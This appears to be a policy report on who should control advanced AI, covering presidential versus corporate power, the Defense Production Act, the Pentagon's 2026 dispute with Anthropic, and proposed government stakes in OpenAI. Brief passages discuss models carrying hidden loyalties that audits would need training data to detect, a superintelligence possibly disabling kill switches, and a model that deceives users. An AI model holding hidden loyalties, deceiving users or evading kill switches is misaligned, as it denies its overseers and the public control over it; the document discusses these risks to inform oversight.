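A chief executive who wanted to seize power would have to overcome the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use their models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. In another scenario, which nobody plans, the government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, and the company gradually acquires political power over the government.

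A president would start with far more power than a company's chief executive. He already commands the armed forces and the intelligence services, and he can classify what he is doing. So executive control looks more dangerous than corporate control as long as the government can still overrule the companies. If the government became too dependent on one company to overrule it, the two dangers would be much closer.

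Civil libertarians have a broader objection to state control. In a paper for the R Street Institute, Thierer says the history of government control over communications technologies shows its dangers for free speech. Rozenshtein says AI could make those dangers worse, because US courts have held that the First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech. An administration under investigation could therefore use AI to flood the country with messages tailored to each voter. AI could also detect and punish every breach of the law. Congress set many penalties expecting prosecutors to ignore minor offences, so complete enforcement would make the same laws much harsher.

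A government could do most of this with AI it bought from a company, so the objection is to how the state uses AI as much as to who owns it. But a company can refuse to sell or challenge a demand in court, which a government laboratory would struggle to do.

The democratic reply is that private control is even less accountable. Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, argues that leaving AI to private companies puts military and intelligence matters beyond public oversight. He adds that Cold War military spending paid for much of the technology behind these companies' wealth, including the internet and satellite navigation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also thinks oligarchs should not control AI. Voters can remove a president, but neither they nor Meta's other shareholders can remove Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the company's votes.

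Public ownership has also worked before. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to take over government factories and lease a federal dam on the Tennessee River. Kim recounts that Congress rejected the offer and that the Tennessee Valley Authority later extended public control over electricity. This is a good precedent for a public AI service but a poor one for a secret AGI project. The authority sold power to customers who could see their bills, but it also supplied the Manhattan Project's uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the public did not know their purpose.

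### Which checks survive secrecy

| Check | On a company head | On a president running a secret AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Customers, competitors and governments can sue and demand documents | Judges often defer on national security, and the government can withhold evidence |
| Elections | Voters can only choose a government that will regulate the company | Voters can remove the president, but without knowing what the project has done |
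| Legislature | Can summon executives and change the law | Can cut off money and hold closed hearings, but depends on the executive for information |
| Competition | Customers and researchers can go elsewhere | None at home if the project has absorbed the companies |
| Shareholders | Can replace the directors, unless a founder controls the votes | None under full state ownership |
| Employees | Can resign, protest or join a competitor | Can refuse or resign, but may go to prison for telling the public why |
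| Publicity | Outsiders can test released models and question the company | Mostly leaks |

Legislatures and employees keep the most power under secrecy. A few members of Congress with security clearance could question the leaders of the project and refuse to fund it. But they would need to know what to ask, and AI makes that harder. The law professor Ashley Deeks describes a "double black box", in which national security secrecy surrounds AI systems that even their designers can't fully explain.

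Speed makes the problem worse. In one of Rozenshtein's invented scenarios, a foreign AI probes the American electricity grid at 3.47 a.m. Within three minutes, a US military AI disrupts the attacker's air defences and power grids, under authority that officials had delegated in advance. An officer learns of the operation at 3.51 and the president at breakfast. Congressional leaders learn of it from CNN later that day. A court could not have stopped the operation, because nobody knew about it until it was over.

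American checks on executive power may also be weakening already. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a fuller version of the article by O'Keefe and colleagues, lists mass firings of inspectors general, the Justice Department's declining independence and the greater difficulty of winning court orders to halt government policies. These trends make a project that relies on internal watchdogs riskier than it would have been a generation ago.

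### Remedies and how they could fail

Keeping several developers is the most direct protection against exclusive access, because they compete to sell their models and each has experts who might notice what another was hiding. A single project could also share its models with companies, but Forethought notes that a government could reverse that policy, whereas competing companies have to keep selling to survive.

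Competition would stop restraining a developer that got too far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when growth accelerates, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose a developer's capability starts at 1 unit and doubles in 12 months, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before, and a competitor follows the same path six months behind. After 18 months the leader has 4 units and the competitor has 2. Four and a half months later the leader has 16 and the competitor has just over 3. The competitor is still only six months behind, but it can no longer do much to restrain the leader.

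Having several developers would not stop a president from buying obedient systems from all of them. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could prevent this by requiring its own approval before the executive branch uses highly capable AI for a given function. He also suggests that emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke. But a president can veto laws like these, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. The president could also interpret them narrowly, or classify the systems they were meant to cover.

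Dividing control over the weights and their use would guard against one person secretly running a model. One body could hold the weights and another could control the data centres, so that neither could start a large task alone. Similarly, two US officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which protects against a rogue officer. But both must obey a valid order from the president, and nobody else has to approve it. Dividing control of an AGI among people whom the president could dismiss would have the same weakness. To limit the president's control, at least one of the parties whose consent is required would have to be outside the executive branch, such as a judge or a body answerable to Congress.

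An independent audit of a model's instructions could catch an open loyalty, such as a rule that the model must obey the president even when a court has ruled against him. The auditor would have to check the instructions in use as well as the published ones, and repeat the check after every update. She would also need the training data, since a hidden loyalty would not appear in any written instruction.

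Even a sincere rule that government AI must obey the law might not help much, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility that biased opinions from that office could authorise harmful uses of AI. A model instructed to defer to such opinions would then break the law by following its instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether developers could make government AI comply automatically with court orders. That would be a better safeguard, but it would work only if someone knew enough about the misuse to go to court.

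Protecting whistleblowers would help expose abuses. Staff would need a secure way to reach Congress or an inspector general, and legal protection when they used it. This could fail if AI had replaced most of the staff, or if the project used AI to read everyone's messages and identify whistleblowers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the AI might report abuses to Congress. That would restore some of the scrutiny the government lost by replacing people, but false alarms would be a nuisance, and a foreign spy might trick the model into revealing secrets.

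Congress could also bar the government from using a military model to watch, prosecute or persuade Americans. US law already bars the army from most police work, but the Insurrection Act lets a president use troops at home in some circumstances, and he has wide discretion to decide when those circumstances exist. A ban with a similar exception would be weakest in a crisis. A ban would also be hard to enforce online. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if an AI broke into an opposition candidate's email, she might be unable to prove that the government was responsible.

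### What allies would have to trust

America's allies would have even less control over the project than its own citizens. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

Chatham House, a British research institute, says that the most coherent strategy for many middle powers is to commit to either the American or the Chinese system in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Such a guarantee is hard to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* warns that these states are rapidly building foreign AI into their defences, often without adequate protection if the supplier withdraws it or legal recourse if the AI makes a mistake.

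A state-run AGI project would make this dependence worse. A Japanese ministry that falls out with one American company can now go to another, because the companies compete for its business. A government that controlled the only supply could withdraw access to win a trade dispute. The ministry also could not know whether the model had a hidden loyalty to Washington. To check thoroughly, it would need the weights and training data, which the US government would be reluctant to share because the ministry could then copy the model.

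Allies have some bargaining power as long as American AI depends on their chips and chip-making machines. Forethought, in a newsletter essay, considers a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. The allies might still fear that Washington would abandon the deal once superintelligence made their help unnecessary. Forethought therefore suggests that they could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access. A president seems unlikely to agree to this. China would also try to get hold of the switches, and a superintelligence might find a way to disable them.

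Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that middle powers build enough capacity of their own to keep some choice, without abandoning useful partnerships, because they can't match the United States or China across the whole technology. A country that could run a good older model on its own chips would lose less if the US government cut it off, though it would still fall behind.

Allies could also ask for a share in the project itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, a coalition of democracies would be better placed to run it than one state or a private company. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, and the arrangement would expire on an agreed date. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty.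 This proposal is in tension with Forethought's doubts about a single Western project, but it only addresses who should be in charge if one project is going to become that powerful.

An expiry date would be difficult to enforce against whoever held the model's weights when it arrived. Votes would also be difficult to enforce if every data centre were in the United States, since the Americans could ignore a vote they lost. To prevent that, the other members would need some of the data centres on their own soil, or a key that the model needed to run.

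## How could the US government take control of an AI company?

A president who wanted to run an AGI project would need chips, researchers and preferably a trained model. Private companies own or employ nearly all of these, and American law gives the president no simple way to take one over. But he can make a company fill government orders first, restrict what it publishes or exports, threaten its other business, or accept shares in it. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with compulsory orders and then tried to cut it off from the defence industry. It was also talking with OpenAI about a gift of shares to the public.

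### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act lets the president issue a priority order, which a supplier has to accept and fill before its other work. The government pays for what it gets, and other customers cannot sue the supplier for the delay. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. He could tell Nvidia, for example, to set aside half its best chips for a government project. Before controlling a product's distribution in the civilian market, he has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, though in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency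 used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for reserving compute would depend on this power.

The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from industry. This would help a president choose which AI company to control, but would not give the president control of it. In October 2023 President Biden used the act in an executive order requiring companies training models above a very high compute threshold to report their safety test results and the measures protecting their model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the act allowed these requirements.

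It is much less clear whether the government could order a company to train a model or change an existing one. A Pentagon request for more computing time on a model it already uses would be an ordinary priority order under the Defense Production Act. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the developer's limits on use, the dispute would be about contract terms. The act's regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and the developer could argue that the limits are among those terms. The Pentagon could reply that a company should not be able to escape the act by adding conditions to its standard contract, and no court has settled the question.

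A demand for a model that never refuses an order would be harder to enforce. Developers cannot edit a finished model as they would ordinary software, and usually have to train a replacement. The company could therefore argue that the Pentagon was ordering a product the company did not sell, which is another ground for refusal under the regulations. It might also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will and won't say. The government's best answer is that the act's definition of services includes work needed to develop a critical technology. Even if that argument succeeded, the researchers could resign, because priority orders do not cover employment contracts.

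Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, but the administration was still using it in autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that on 22 October Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence and invoked the part of the act that allows financial support. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports that the government planned to spend $150 million to raise petrol and diesel output. The powers over priorities and allocation have normally expired on the same date as the financing power, so they were presumably in force too.

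Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. If the government can treat petrol prices as a defence matter, it would have little trouble treating AGI as one too.

### Seizing a company without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president's order needs authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had no such authority. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it.

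Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been even more influential. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, though Truman's lawyers said the process was too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a president who seized an AI company today would be in a weak position under Jackson's test.

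One narrower power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets a president take over a plant if its owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. To use it against an AI company, the government would have to persuade a court that a trained model counts as an article or material and that a data centre counts as a plant. Congress could avoid that argument by passing a new law.

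A ruling based on *Youngstown* might also come too late to help an AI company. The steel owners got their mills back within two months, but officials who held a company's model weights for that long could copy them. A judge who ordered the weights returned could not be sure that the officials had destroyed every copy.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally interpret this as market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the price of its November 2026 share offering, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That is about 11 times what a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost today, and the money would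 buy only one of several frontier companies.

The government might have to pay compensation even if it took only the weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets, and weights that a company keeps to itself are probably trade secrets. Their price would be hard to settle. The company could still sell its model after the government copied the weights, but it would lose much of its value if the government gave the copy to competitors.

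The government may also have to pay compensation when it takes control of a company temporarily. It took over coal mines during the Second World War, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it compensate one owner for losses from that period. The government normally owes nothing beyond any contract price when it issues a priority order or a security rule, because the company keeps its property.

### Secrecy and export controls

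Several other laws let the government restrict a company's research without acquiring the company. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor not to publish or patent an invention if disclosing it would harm national security, and thousands of these orders are in force. However, the orders only apply to inventions in patent applications, so an AI company can avoid them by keeping its methods as trade secrets.

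Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence to send chips or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, so officials could influence who works on a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Export controls can stop a company from sharing its weights, but they don't require the company to give the weights to the government.

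Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. If an AI model worked out a new bomb design, the design could be secret as soon as it appeared on the screen. The rule does not cover the model's weights or AI research in general. Congress could write a similar law for AGI, and it could go as far as the original 1946 act, which made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country.

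### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The dispute over Claude shows what a government can do to a company without owning or seizing it. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute that followed.

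Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these limits, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop prohibited uses.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its tools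 within the law, and that no company should have a veto.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that the company was essential to it.

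On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. He warned of civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth never issued the threatened order under the Defense Production Act.

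On 3 March he formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. His main evidence was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

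### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations while the case continued. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. As quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of military AI during a war. The final rulings also differed:

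| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Designation permanently blocked | Designation in force, with a rehearing request pending |

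Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert sabotage and does not apply to openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

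*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic, which argued that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown this. Declining to buy from a company is very different from seizing it, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit read the wider definition to mean that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after installation. It found that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, and found no connection with the company's public statements. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but called this harmless.

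Some of the evidence for the risk was thin. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer one agency's questions, and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. In Lin's account, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Still, the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and a commander could reasonably worry about a model that might refuse an instruction in battle.

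The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to resolve. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract and came two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But the Pentagon's own memorandum listed hostility in the press among its reasons for the designation, so the designation very likely had some connection with Anthropic's public statements.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because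 the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of 20 November the court had not decided on the request, and one designation of Anthropic was blocked while the other remained in force.

Neither side had softened its position. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms is much broader than the two limits in the court record. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a better case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty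 created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon could do far more damage to Anthropic by frightening other companies than by cancelling its own contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least 20 times the contract's average annual value. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no legal basis, but some contractors began to reconsider using Claude before a court had ruled on it.

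Yet the pressure did not make Anthropic drop its two limits. Its shares began trading on 19 November and closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price. A company with many commercial customers can evidently survive losing the Pentagon's business. The full measures might still have harmed Anthropic, but Lin had blocked the broadest of them since March.

The government also needed Anthropic's technology. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after talks collapsed. In April, Anthropic offered government agencies access to Mythos, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, and White House officials discussed working with the company. If a company's model is much better than its competitors', excluding the company also harms the government.

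Exclusion is therefore a poor way to obtain AGI from an unwilling company, but a better way to influence the terms on which companies sell. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in before the deadline, and larger ones can see how much business they may lose by refusing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* observes that the ruling could let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American ones whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. If the ruling stands, a company's ability to refuse the state would be a weaker check on executive power, because the state could make refusal much more expensive.

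### Intel, OpenAI and a public stake

Buying shares is a friendlier approach, and the Trump administration has done it often. By July 2026 it had announced 30 investments involving direct ownership, worth $26.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). In the largest, in August 2025, it bought about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. The government paid with grant money left over from the Biden administration, so it didn't have to ask Congress for more. It became Intel's largest shareholder, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

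In June 2026, news came out that the government might also take shares in AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that White House officials had already been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and an investment fund would pass some of the returns to American households. Trump confirmed that the government was considering the idea and spoke of making the public "a partner with the companies". He also said that on some economic questions he was not so far apart from Bernie Sanders, who wanted the government to own half of each company.

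On 2 July Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested 5 per cent from each leading AI company. In September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that price, its contribution would be worth

$1.4 trillion × 0.05 = $70 billion.

The gift is large but comes to only about $200 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, each person would receive about $8 annually. The fund might have to sell shares to do even that, since OpenAI was still losing money.

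Such a stake would give the government very little control over OpenAI. Even if the government's shares carried votes, the other owners could outvote it 19 to 1. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has appointed the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025, so the government could not choose them even with a larger ordinary shareholding. Directors and managers decide which models to train and when to release them, and an ordinary shareholder cannot order them to hand over the weights.

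The US government received a single "golden share" in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share carries no claim on profits, but it lets the president block certain plant closures or a move of the headquarters. A golden share in OpenAI that covered the release of models or the transfer of weights would give him more control than the proposed $70 billion stake.

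The OpenAI proposal seems to have made little public progress since the summer. In mid-July it was still an idea without published terms, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September was about internal controls and audits.

### Public return, conflicts and bailouts

Supporters of a government stake argue that the public should share in AI's profits, especially if AI replaces many people's work. A stake would cost taxpayers nothing if the company donated it, and its value could rise long before the company had any taxable profits. But the government already takes a larger share of profits through corporation tax. On $100 of profit, the 21 per cent federal tax takes $21, and a 5 per cent share of the remaining $79 is $3.95. Raising the tax rate by five percentage points would bring in another $5 and would also apply to companies that had donated nothing, without making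 the government a shareholder.

A government with shares in an AI company would have a financial reason to regulate it gently. If officials blocked a dangerous model and OpenAI's share price fell by 10 per cent, the public fund would lose $7 billion. Kalash proposes a separate fund without voting rights, which would keep its managers out of the company's decisions, but the president and Congress would still know that strict regulation could reduce the value of the shares.

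The Anthropic dispute suggests a more specific conflict of interest, because the same administration decides which companies may supply the Pentagon. If it held shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, excluding Anthropic could increase the value of its investment. Altman's suggestion that every leading company should contribute would reduce this favouritism, but it would also give the government a stake in the growth of the whole industry.

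Companies also might not feel free to refuse a request for shares. A company approached now would know about the Anthropic dispute, and might think it reasonable to give up 5 per cent to stay on good terms with the administration. The dispute did not prompt OpenAI's first offer of a stake, because the talks with Altman had already begun.

Investors may also assume that the government would rescue a company it partly owned. The company could then borrow more cheaply than its competitors and take greater risks. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had this advantage for decades without any government shareholding, because investors thought the housing market depended on them too much for the government to let them fail. The Treasury put about $190 billion into the two companies after they failed in 2008. A 5 per cent stake in an AI company might therefore raise expectations of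 a bailout less than the armed forces' dependence on its models would, though paying dividends to millions of households would increase the political pressure for a bailout.

Rescuing a failing company is the easiest way for a government to acquire a controlling share of it. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion, and in return the government received nearly 80 per cent of the company. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found the terms unlawful but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017. An AI company that had lost its investors' support might have to accept similar terms, and the government could then gain control for a small fraction of the company's former value.

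## How far has Washington gone already?

As of December 2026, the United States had no publicly known state-led AGI project. The federal government was buying a great deal of AI, asking developers to regulate themselves and helping them sell abroad. No public measure directed an agency to build AGI, paid a company to do so or let officials decide what a company trains.

The official vocabulary suggests otherwise. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Pentagon then renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, without changing its programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence"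 to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". If he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, that would be the bid for dominance that Schmidt warns about. Under the September order, he may only have meant that the Pentagon wants good AI software, but a Chinese analyst could easily read the statement as a bid for dominance.

The measures themselves are more modest:

| Measure | Date | What the government is mainly doing | Can it enforce compliance? |
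|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | 24 November 2025 | Using AI for science | Binds the Energy Department; companies join by agreement |
| Classified-network agreements | May 2026 | Using AI for defence | Only as far as the contracts go |
| Executive order on frontier models | 2 June 2026 | Using AI for cyber defence, and asking to see new models early | Binds agencies; developers may decline |
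| National security memorandum | 5 June 2026 | Using AI, with some control over suppliers | Binds agencies, which can put its terms in contracts |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Asking developers to control themselves | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Coordinating policy and demanding incident reports | Only through its members' own agencies |
| Justice Department task force | 5 November 2026 | Prosecuting misuse of AI | Yes, under existing law |
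| Export packages | 16 November 2026 | Competing for foreign customers | Companies apply if they want to |
| Rule on remote access to chips | 19 November 2026 | Holding China back | Yes |

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission sounds the most like a state AGI project. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* on the administration's website. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and puts it under the Energy Department, whose national laboratories grew out of that project.

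Its aim is to speed up science. The department is to combine supercomputers and commercial cloud services with decades of federal research data. Scientists would use these to train models for particular fields, and AI agents would suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and sometimes run them in robotic laboratories. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the system working on one of them. Officials hope to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

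AGI is not among the order's goals. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor can be far better than any physicist at that task and useless at almost everything else. Genesis is therefore closer to the AI-for-science part of Aguirre's Apollo project than to the Manhattan Project he calls reckless. The research agents are a partial exception. Although the order doesn't assign anyone to use them for AI research, an agent that can plan chemistry experiments might also be able to plan experiments on AI models, which is a step towards recursive self-improvement.

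The department has substantial computing resources, though not exceptional ones by the industry's standards. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine that Nvidia and Oracle would help to build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. That is enough to train a capable general model. However, Elon Musk's company xAI already had a site with 100,000 chips of an older type in 2024, and the department has to share its machines among thousands of scientists. A government racing to build AGI would presumably want a much larger machine and reserve it for that work.

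In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, signed memoranda of understanding to help with the mission. Such memoranda normally record what both sides hope to do and leave either free to withdraw. The order also makes the mission depend on money from Congress.

### AI for soldiers and spies

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Anthropic was presumably not one of them, since the Pentagon still classed it as a supply-chain risk. The agreements are ordinary procurement. The Pentagon can hold a company to what it has agreed to supply, but the agreements give it no say in what the company trains next.

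The national security memorandum of 5 June goes further. It tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to buy from several vendors. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum that, in the White House's view, had left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Competition among suppliers also strengthens the government's bargaining position, because a company that is one of eight will find it harder to insist on limits than one the military can't do without.

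Agencies must also make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Commanders don't want a model's behaviour to change during a battle, but developers often modify models to make them safer. If a company learned that its model sometimes deceives users, it would need permission to correct the military's copies, and officers in the middle of an operation might prefer a fault they knew about to an update they hadn't tested. The rule is a small piece of soft nationalisation because it moves a decision about the model from the company to the state without any change of ownership, although it applies only to systems that the armed forces use.

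The fact sheet promises that the government will never use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans. This doesn't address Anthropic's concern in its dispute with the Pentagon that the law allows too much surveillance.

The memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities "to run future AI systems at scale", and for a reserve of outside experts the government can call on. A state AGI project would need both. Much the same chips can run and train models, so a secret project could develop inside such a facility. The government has hidden a project of this size before, but it would probably find it harder now. Companies already hold most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, and people in the industry would notice if a few hundred well-known colleagues dropped out of contact.

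Most known military spending on AI pays for deploying existing technology. In July, for example, the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on its data platform, according to ExecutiveGov. That is less than 1 per cent of what an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost per year today.

### What the 30 days cover

News reports often describe the executive order of 2 June as giving the government 30 days with a new model before the public gets it. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out something different. It told officials to design a voluntary process within 60 days, which would work like this:

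1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. If the director of the National Security Agency decides that it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
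4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and electricity companies can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally good model.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to sell it from 1 May, the government could see it as early as 30 January, 91 days before it went on sale. The government could also get much less time, since 30 days is a maximum. If the company had no early partners, the period would presumably end at the public release, but the order doesn't cover that case.

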